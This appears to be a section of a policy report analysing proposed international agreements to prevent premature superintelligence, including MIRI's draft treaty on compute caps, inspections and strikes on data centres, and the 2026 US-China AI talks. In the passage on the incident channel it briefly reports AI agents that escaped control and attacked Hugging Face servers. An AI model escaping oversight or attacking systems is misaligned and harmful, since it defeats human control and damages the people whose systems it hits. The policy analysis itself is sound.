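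The consensus rule also weakens enforcement between the United States and China. Any party may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the Council must approve it unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. The drafters modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

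To make up for this, the draft relies on national intelligence agencies. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, receive everything the technical body learned, and promise not to obstruct each other's satellites and other means of surveillance. If one caught the other cheating, the Council could not declare a violation without the cheating country's agreement, so the real sanction would be the threat to abandon the treaty.

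### Training runs, chips and research

The draft measures groups of chips by comparing them with Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| What the limit covers | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
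| Training a model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| A group of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

Developers had already passed the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP when MIRI published the draft agreement. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The agreement would let people keep using those models. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

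The middle band would affect fairly ordinary research. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Sixteen H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. For a longer run, a laboratory in São Paulo would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for inspectors from both countries to approve the run on site. The technical body could grant exemptions for activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology.

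Under Article V, parties have 120 days after entry into force to find every group of chips above the limit, move it into a declared facility and register it. They must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Private owners keep their chips and can use them remotely.

Articles VI and VII add monitoring of chip factories and what the chips do. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the work operators declare. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch the chips off.

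Article VIII restricts research, since a cap on compute achieves little if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

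The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think this ban can work because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Such a small workforce would make the ban easier to enforce against large projects, but would help much less against a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary computers, who the drafters admit would be harder to notice.

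A government could also abuse the power to track researchers and control computing. The drafters reply that the present race is a greater threat to freedom, because the first people to control a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten of them, might hold unrivalled power. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near, since the surveillance would begin at once.

### Denying chips to outsiders

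The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody else did, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore requires parties to help, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop development in states outside the agreement.

The first measure, in Article VI, is a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties. Parties would also need the technical body's approval to sell them other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made with a 28-nanometre process or finer. That includes the processors in phones and many of the chips in cars. Non-parties could still rent monitored computing power from parties, though the drafters say the coalition could end that access too. Economic sanctions could follow.

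This goes further than the Montreal Protocol's trade limits or the existing American controls on AI chips. Few countries could withstand it for long if the United States, China and Taiwan's chip factories were all inside the system. Taiwan is a problem because China claims it as Chinese territory and would object to Taiwan signing as a state. The drafters suggest that Taiwan instead declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

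Refusing to sell chips doesn't violate the rule that treaties bind only consenting states, since a country can generally choose what it exports, subject to its trade agreements. But it is still coercive, and it may not get states to join early. A government that joined in the first year would have to register its chips, stop its larger training runs and restrict its researchers, while one that waited could free-ride and keep training with the chips it had.

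The drafters would deal with non-members mainly by letting only members keep buying and operating AI chips in large numbers. Chips last only a few years, so a non-member's advantage would fade. The drafters also expect governments to join once they understand the danger, but this assumes that governments will agree about the risk, which they do not today.

Article XV of the draft requires a state that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The drafters wanted to prevent a repeat of North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the requirement gives governments another reason not to join, because they could not keep this hardware if they left. The United States or China would lose most of its AI industry by leaving.

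### Protective actions and the law on force

Article XII lets a party take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to start. These can include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The target may be another party, a non-party or a private group. Parties should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations".

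Any force must be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat is gone. Parties may not use it as a pretext for annexation or regime change. The attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop.

A party would not need permission to attack. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The exception for time-sensitive situations is also broad, because a government could describe almost any large training run as urgent.

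The drafters base this power to use force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and the Charter otherwise forbids force unless the Security Council authorises it. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept a strike against a danger that might appear later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike unanimously.

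The drafters cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but do not discuss Osirak. These cases show that states sometimes act this way, but not that the law allows it. A supporter could answer that states would be unable to respond once a superintelligence existed, so any self-defence would have to come before then. That argument needs strong evidence that the danger is real and close, and experts disagree about both.

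Parties to the agreement would promise not to treat a protective action as aggression and not to retaliate. A state can consent to foreign force on its own territory, but lawyers disagree about how far it can consent years in advance, and no treaty can override the UN Charter. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to act to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited this right when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there.

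Article XII refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" the agreement, but a state cannot violate a treaty that does not bind it. If India did not join and a party bombed a data centre there, India, which has nuclear weapons, could claim to be the victim of an armed attack and respond in self-defence.

The drafters reply that governments frightened enough by superintelligence would use force whatever the treaty said. They add that stating the conditions openly makes the threat clearer to anyone tempted to cheat and lets the treaty limit the use of force. A credible warning might indeed stop a project before it began, but an express right to attack would also encourage suspicious governments to hide their data centres or put them under military protection, and secrecy would make inspection harder. The drafters acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats implicit. Negotiators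 could drop Article XII and keep the chip controls.

### How long compute stays easy to monitor

The case for acting soon depends on the size of today's training runs. Frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which are made in very few factories and housed in buildings that use a lot of power. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Better algorithms will shrink training runs towards the sizes that are harder to detect.

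*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after one year a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that originally needed 3 × 10^24, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. After two years, it would allow a model as capable as one that originally needed nine times the cap, or 36 times the cap (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP) if efficiency improved sixfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

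The table extends this calculation and gives the number of H100s needed to train, within 100 days, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP at the start. Like the drafters' examples, it assumes that the chips run at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic.

| Years after the start | Threefold: cap admits what once needed | Threefold: H100s needed | Sixfold: cap admits what once needed | Sixfold: H100s needed |
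|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1,170 | 1 × 10^24 | 1,170 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 390 | 6 × 10^24 | 195 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 130 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 32 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 43 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 5 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 14 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1 |

With threefold gains, training such a model would take 14 H100s after about four years. That is below the limit of 16, so a developer could use an unregistered group of chips. With sixfold gains, this would be possible in less than two and a half years.

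These figures are rough. The range that Ho and colleagues gave is equivalent to about twofold to fivefold a year, so sixfold is a pessimistic case. Progress is also uneven. They credited one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, with cutting the computing power needed sevenfold. Savings found on large clusters may not carry over fully to small ones. An effective research ban would slow this progress, which is why the drafters consider Article VIII essential.

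The draft has a procedure for lowering the cap. The technical body would test models trained within the limits, and its head could change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. To keep blocking models as capable as those banned at the start, the cap would have to fall within two years to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if training became three times as efficient each year, or 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP if it became six times as efficient.

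Either the United States or China could refuse such a cut. The drafters value the consensus rule because it stops one government from loosening the limits. But a fixed limit becomes looser over time even if no one changes it, so a deadlock would favour whichever government wanted weaker limits. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten their timetable by a qualified majority, but in a council of two, any majority has to be unanimous.

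Delay also changes what inspectors must look for. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. Models have improved considerably since then. Once models can do much of the research themselves, inspectors must also check what people use them for, which is harder and more intrusive.

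Waiting would make verification easier in some ways. The drafters think chip designers might need two to five years to build in tamper-resistant controls that would let inspectors monitor chips remotely. Until then, the agreement would depend on people visiting data centres, which governments might find harder to accept than remote monitoring.

### A treaty that pauses one model at a time

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Government AI safety institutes would test each model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, the state responsible would have to pause development of that model, but work on others could continue. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify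 their customers and report how much compute those customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

This demands less of governments at the start, and several countries already have such institutes. The weak point is the testing, since Britain's institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still not be able to help a novice make a weapon. Two governments could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether to pause.

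The proposal does not settle what happens when the evidence is unclear. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But states must pause a model only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. An institute may also be able to examine closely only the models developed in its own country. Other governments would then have to trust the American and Chinese institutes to stop companies from their own countries.

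MIRI's drafters object to waiting for such a warning because nobody can reliably predict when training will produce dangerous abilities. By the time a test detects them, the model exists and someone might steal it. But a frightening test result could create the political support that a general halt lacks. Scholefield and her co-authors accept that governments may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents. Their treaty would probably be easier to sign than MIRI's but would protect less well against abilities that appear suddenly.

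### When the limits should end

MIRI's agreement has no end date. Its drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems, meaning problems in making AI pursue the goals people intend. They would also want expert consensus, strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored AI project, but they leave the exact conditions open.

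In July 2026 Finke considered how a treaty with a compute cap like the one in the MIRI draft could end once it had achieved its purpose. None of the earlier arms control and environmental treaties he examined specified conditions for this. Their exit provisions mostly deal with states that want to leave before then.

None of the conditions he considers for lifting the limits is fully satisfactory. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be little evidence that more powerful models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident. Experts might judge the danger better, but governments may not want to leave the decision to them.

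Finke therefore recommends an agreement in two stages. In the first, limits would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend this stage by two years or let the agreement end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far, and members might need to respond if a capable outsider began building one.

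| | MIRI's draft | Conditional treaty | Finke's two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | Any model that poses an unacceptable risk | Training above a compute limit |
| When it stops | At entry into force | When safety institutes find the risk | At the start |
| Who decides on changes | The United States and China | Safety institutes set the threshold | The parties |
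| When it ends | No end date | Not specified | After five years, or seven with an extension, unless the parties agree on conditions |
| Terms for leaving | 12 months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters | Not specified | Four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances |

What happens if talks fail affects bargaining as much as the conditions do. Suppose, as in the earlier example of agenda power, that a treaty's strictness runs from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban), and that one government wants 8 and another wants 3. Under MIRI's draft, limits of 9 would stay in place until both governments agreed to change them. The cautious government would accept nothing below 7, because anything lower is further from 8 than 9 is. Under Finke's plan, failure would eventually bring the limits down to 0, and the less cautious government would accept nothing above 6 for the same reason.

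An agreement with no end date therefore favours a government that wants to wait over one in a hurry. The government in a hurry would find Finke's version, which has an end date, much easier to sign, but the other might still prefer that version to no agreement. MIRI's drafters accept that a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be long enough.

### Publishing a draft without a seat at the table

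MIRI has no vote in any negotiation and does not control chips or a market. Its researchers published the draft so that governments would have a text ready if they suddenly wanted one, which MIRI says might happen after an alarming crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support. It expects the United States and China to begin with smaller steps, such as sharing information and warning each other of major training runs.

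Writing out a full text also exposes problems that a general call for a ban can hide, such as how to define a group of chips, how to include Taiwan and how inspectors may check a military data centre. So far the draft's visible influence is on other researchers, such as Finke, who built his analysis on it. Finke's paper is not entirely independent, because Aaron Scher, one of MIRI's four drafters, commented on it.

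An earlier draft treaty written outside government had mixed results. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and campaigners wrote a model treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, and Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations. The model gave sympathetic governments something to work from. Twenty years later, 122 states adopted a treaty banning the weapons. That treaty was much shorter than the model and left most of the verification for later, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

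MIRI's draft could also do harm, because opponents can cite Article XII to portray any AI treaty as a plan to bomb data centres, even one that does not provide for such attacks. The draft's technical parts are the most likely to end up in a treaty, since negotiators short of time often copy definitions and inspection procedures from existing texts. Governments are much less likely to let a research group decide who sits on the Executive Council or when a state may use force.

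## Talks between the United States and China in 2026

MIRI's draft would put the United States and China jointly in charge of stopping superintelligence. So far the two governments have promised only to exchange views on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and nothing they have announced limits what a company may train or release. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

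### What the two sides agreed

Trump's visit to Beijing in May was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that they also agreed to start new talks on AI safety.

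US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, held the first of these talks in New York in September. The meeting was part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As he left on 26 September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold another round of these talks by November.

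In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, published by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The United States had not published an account of the talks when NDTV published *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). In September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails.

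Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As VOA points out, no written statement from the talks mentions this.

| Commitment | Meeting | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| New talks on AI safety | Beijing, May | Press reports |
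| A continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Washington, September | Written statements by both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents | Washington, September | Written statements by both governments |
| Closer coordination on AI safety, with AI under human control | Shenzhen, November | Chinese written statement |
| "Joint guardrails" | Shenzhen, November | Trump's remarks to reporters |
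| Humans involved in military decisions | Shenzhen, November | Bessent's television interview |

Only the American side has described the Shenzhen understanding, and nobody has claimed that it is legally binding. A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given Denmark, but in that case Denmark had a written record of what the minister said.

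Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would stop a drone from choosing its own target, while the second might allow it if a person had ordered the wider operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. The second, narrower version fits better with American policy, since the United States was resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva that week.

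The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump has said Xi will attend the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. Trade will probably dominate that meeting, because the two countries still have tariff cuts to settle and their trade truce runs out on 10 January.

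### One dialogue with two names

The American statement in September called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the White House said both presidents had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump later said Xi liked it. But Chinese ministries and state media have continued to write "artificial intelligence", as does the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

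The difference is harmless in a summit statement but would matter in a treaty. Suppose the two countries promised to keep "super intelligence" out of nuclear command. One government could read this as covering all AI, and the other as covering only AI that far exceeds human ability, which would exclude today's systems. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the terms of a treaty written in two languages are presumed to mean the same in both, but that presumption does not help if the two sides never agreed on a meaning, so the drafters would need to define the term.

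The two sides also disagree about what the talks should cover. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published on 12 November by the state newspaper China Daily, accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had already said that chip controls were not on the agenda, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang, 2026), a commentary on the September talks. Four days after the editorial, Washington announced its new rule on rented chips. American negotiators are therefore asking for cooperation on safety while refusing to discuss looser chip controls, which are probably what China wants most.

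### Why analysts call these steps confidence-building measures

War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, classes the September agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they do not restrain AI development, change the balance of power or provide for verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises, make rivals less likely to misread each other, while arms control limits the weapons themselves.

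The best-known confidence-building measure is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft. That agreement did not require either navy to give up any ships, but it was legally binding, so a confidence-building measure need not be informal.

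In spring 2026, an AI-generated American intelligence report contained a false claim that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Wang, citing CNN, writes that American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst stopped the operation. With a working AI incident channel, American officials could have asked Beijing about the cargo first, although they might not have believed the answer. The channel would not have made the AI tool more accurate or required anyone to check its report.

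The governments have not settled when they must use the channel. Wang says the open questions include who decides whether an incident is serious and whether one side can set the threshold alone. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* also describes the mechanism's scope as unclear. When AI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, an American company, in July 2026, Washington could have treated the attack as a domestic matter, even though Beijing might have wanted to know that such agents had escaped control.

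Governments can abandon these measures easily. In August 2022 China cancelled its maritime safety meetings with the US military after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings did not resume until 2024. The two militaries held the latest meeting in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a separate memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

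Talks can be useful even if they lead to nothing more. Former American officials told Chow that the AI dialogue could give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Abiri wants the two sides to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system as their next topic. That would fit Bessent's plan to compare testing methods and would not require either country to slow down.

### What each side rejects

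At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle AI. He called it "almost completely good", but said its bad elements needed watching. He has long argued that regulation would hold back American companies and help China take the lead. He seems to object to rules that an international body would write and apply to American companies, which would explain why he can reject them and still announce guardrails with Xi.

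In The Daily Signal's May article *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He said the United States would start with its own practices and values and then "roll those out to the world".

Chinese experts object to calls for AI developers to slow down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong in early December, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published essays urging more caution. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute on AI strategy, thought the pace should depend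 on scientific evidence and market conditions, not on appeals from powerful people with interests at stake.

These advisers and academics were not stating official policy, and they did not dismiss the danger. Gong proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports modelled on civil aviation, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to improve itself. Most of what both sides say is compatible with an agreement on testing and reporting, but not with a cap on training compute.

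### Dividing the gains before anyone has won

Some researchers argue that rivals should agree while the outcome of the race is uncertain, because an agreement then works like insurance against losing. Suppose the winner takes all the gains from advanced AI, the loser gets nothing, and each government values a share s of the gains at √s. A certain half is then worth about 0.71, while a coin toss for everything is worth 0.5 on average, so a government would much prefer the certain half.

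At even odds, racing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 to each side. A guaranteed share s is worth √s, so it equals the value of racing when s is a quarter. Both sides therefore accept any split from 25:75 to 75:25. If one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.8 to it and 0.2 to its rival. The leader needs a share of at least 0.8², or 64 per cent, and its rival at least 0.2², or 4 per cent.

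| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Leader's share in any deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25–75% |
| 60% | 36% | 16% | 36–84% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 64–96% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.25–99.75% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A deal is possible until it is certain which side will win, but as one side pulls ahead, the terms shift in its favour and there is less room to bargain. The side that is behind has the most to gain from signing early. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, came after the United States had already built the bomb.

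The result depends on the assumption that governments value gains by the square root of their share. If they valued gains in proportion to their share, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race would insist on 80 per cent of the gains and its rival on 20 per cent, so neither would benefit from agreeing. A risk of disaster would still give them a reason to agree. If racing had a 10 per cent chance of leaving both with nothing, two evenly matched sides would each expect 45 per cent of the gains from racing, and a deal that avoided the disaster would leave another 10 per cent to divide.

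A deal also requires both sides to hold roughly compatible views of their odds of winning. If each believes it has an 80 per cent chance, each demands 64 per cent and no split can satisfy both. In this model, agreement becomes impossible once both put their own chances above about 71 per cent. Both sides could easily be that optimistic. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, while Wang cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that imply people would prefer the best American model's answer to the best Chinese model's only about 55 per cent of the time. Neither comparison is enough to predict who would win a race to superintelligence.

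### What would hold the winner to the bargain

Suppose the two countries agree to share the gains equally and the United States then builds superintelligence first. To keep its promise, it would have to give up half of the gains, and China might no longer be able to force it to do so. If the Chinese government expected this, it would have little reason to stop racing in exchange for the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer the bargain to a race, but they cannot reach it because one of them will later be able to break it.

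The loser might still have some power, because it would keep its nuclear weapons unless the winner's AI found a way to disable them. The two governments could also share the benefits as they went along, for example by giving each other access to new models every year, so that neither had to trust the other to hand over a huge share at the end. This would require the United States to help China keep up, which its chip controls are meant to prevent.

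A change of government is a more ordinary risk. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump has about two years left in office. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that the summits would prove their value if they led to institutions that could settle disputes without the presidents.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) pointed out that when states expect an agreement to last, they have more to lose by breaking it, which makes it easier to enforce, but they also have more to gain by holding out for better terms before they sign.

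For example, two countries must choose between a deal that gives one of them 60 a year and the other 40, and a deal that does the reverse. They get nothing until they agree. If the deal will matter for the next six years, a country that accepts 40 at once collects 240. It could refuse for two years, get 60 a year for the remaining four, and do just as well. If the deal will matter for sixty years, it could refuse for twenty years and still do as well as if it had accepted 40 at once. The other country can make the same calculation, so both may wait.

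An agreement to divide the gains from superintelligence permanently would therefore be about the hardest kind to negotiate. A short agreement, such as Finke's five-year first stage, gives each government less reason to fight over every clause. But near the end of a short agreement, a government has little left to lose by cheating. Fearon also assumes that waiting does fairly little harm, but two governments that feared a disaster within a few years would not hold out for long.

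### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

Matthijs Maas and a co-author propose a technical way to make promises more credible in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025). Governments would agree on a treaty and require certain AI agents to follow it. An agent would carry out its user's instructions unless doing so would violate the treaty. If an official ordered an agent to schedule a training run above an agreed cap, the agent would refuse. Each government would need a way to check that the other's agents had this restriction.

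AI agents that refuse to help break a treaty are appealing because AI may do much of the work that breaking one requires. A government that relied on such agents to run its data centres could not easily cheat without replacing them, and inspectors might notice the replacement.

But the official in the example could give the job to a human engineer, or to another model trained without the restriction. Inspectors would need to know that the government was using the same model they had tested, and that nobody had retrained it since. Developers also cannot yet guarantee that a model will follow any rules in unfamiliar situations. Treaties are often vague on purpose, so two models trained in different countries might interpret the same clause differently, and the governments would have to decide which interpretation applies.

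Treaty-following agents are weakest as a commitment device after one state has won the race, when the commitment problem is worst. The winner could presumably alter its own systems, unless it was unable to remove the restriction. Few governments would accept a restriction they could not remove, because a mistake in the treaty or the training would then be permanent. The agents look more useful for routine duties, such as reporting chip sales, than for holding a winner to its promise.

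### Whether both sides would prefer restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is better understood as a trust problem, in which each country races because it fears that the other will. They reason that a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to provoke a war or escape human control, so even the country in front would be safer if nobody raced. Their view differs from the discussion so far, which has assumed that each side would like to win.

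The table gives one set of values that fits this argument, with the American result first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the United States were sure that China would hold back, it would hold back too, because the result of mutual restraint is 4 and the result of racing alone is 3. If it expected China to race, it would race too. Holding back becomes the better choice once it thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is at least two in three. Inspections can lower that threshold to one in two if they catch cheating early enough to raise the result of holding back alone from 0 to 1.

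This is a hopeful picture because it makes hotlines, test results and inspections valuable in themselves. But it depends on the value of racing alone. If that value were 5 instead of 3, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and reassurance would achieve nothing. Trump's view that the technology is almost completely good, and Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, suggest that the value is closer to 5 for the United States. Gao's priorities suggest the same for China.

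Even governments that would prefer mutual restraint may not believe each other. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, although the United States had given up its own. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. A president who wanted restraint would also have to impose it on companies that expect to profit from the race.

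Katzke and Futerman are probably right about what would happen if both governments came to see superintelligence as uncontrollable. Trump said of the technology in November that "it may be too super", but public statements in 2026 do not show that either government holds that view.

### What a two-power deal would mean for everyone else

Other states would have no duty to obey a treaty between the United States and China, so Britain, India or the United Arab Emirates could still train models that the two largest developers had agreed not to build. They would also have had no say in the definitions, the tests or the acceptable level of risk, even though a disaster could affect them.

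The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how outsiders can weaken a bilateral deal. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, while China, which was not a party, built large numbers of them. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it blamed Russian violations, but American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build the missiles. An AI treaty between the United States and China could face the same pressure sooner if a third country were only a couple of years behind them, as MIRI's drafters estimate.

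Leading powers can avoid this by letting others join. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in July 1963 to negotiate the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a short text that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October. More than a hundred other states joined. France and China, the states that most wanted new weapons, refused and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

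The United States and China could pressure outsiders by restricting exports, but they would need help from countries that had no part in the deal. One is the Netherlands, where ASML, the company that makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, is based. According to *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي*, a report by the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that export controls were for the Netherlands to decide, and he opposed an American bill to tighten them. He and his Chinese counterpart also backed multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations.

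China may care more than the United States about including other countries, since it has proposed an international AI organisation. American plans for the G20 summit suggest less interest in including them. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said American officials had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a backdrop for Trump's meeting with Xi. The other G20 members will attend, but they may not learn what the two presidents have agreed until it is announced at a press conference.

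## Coalitions that start without the United States and China

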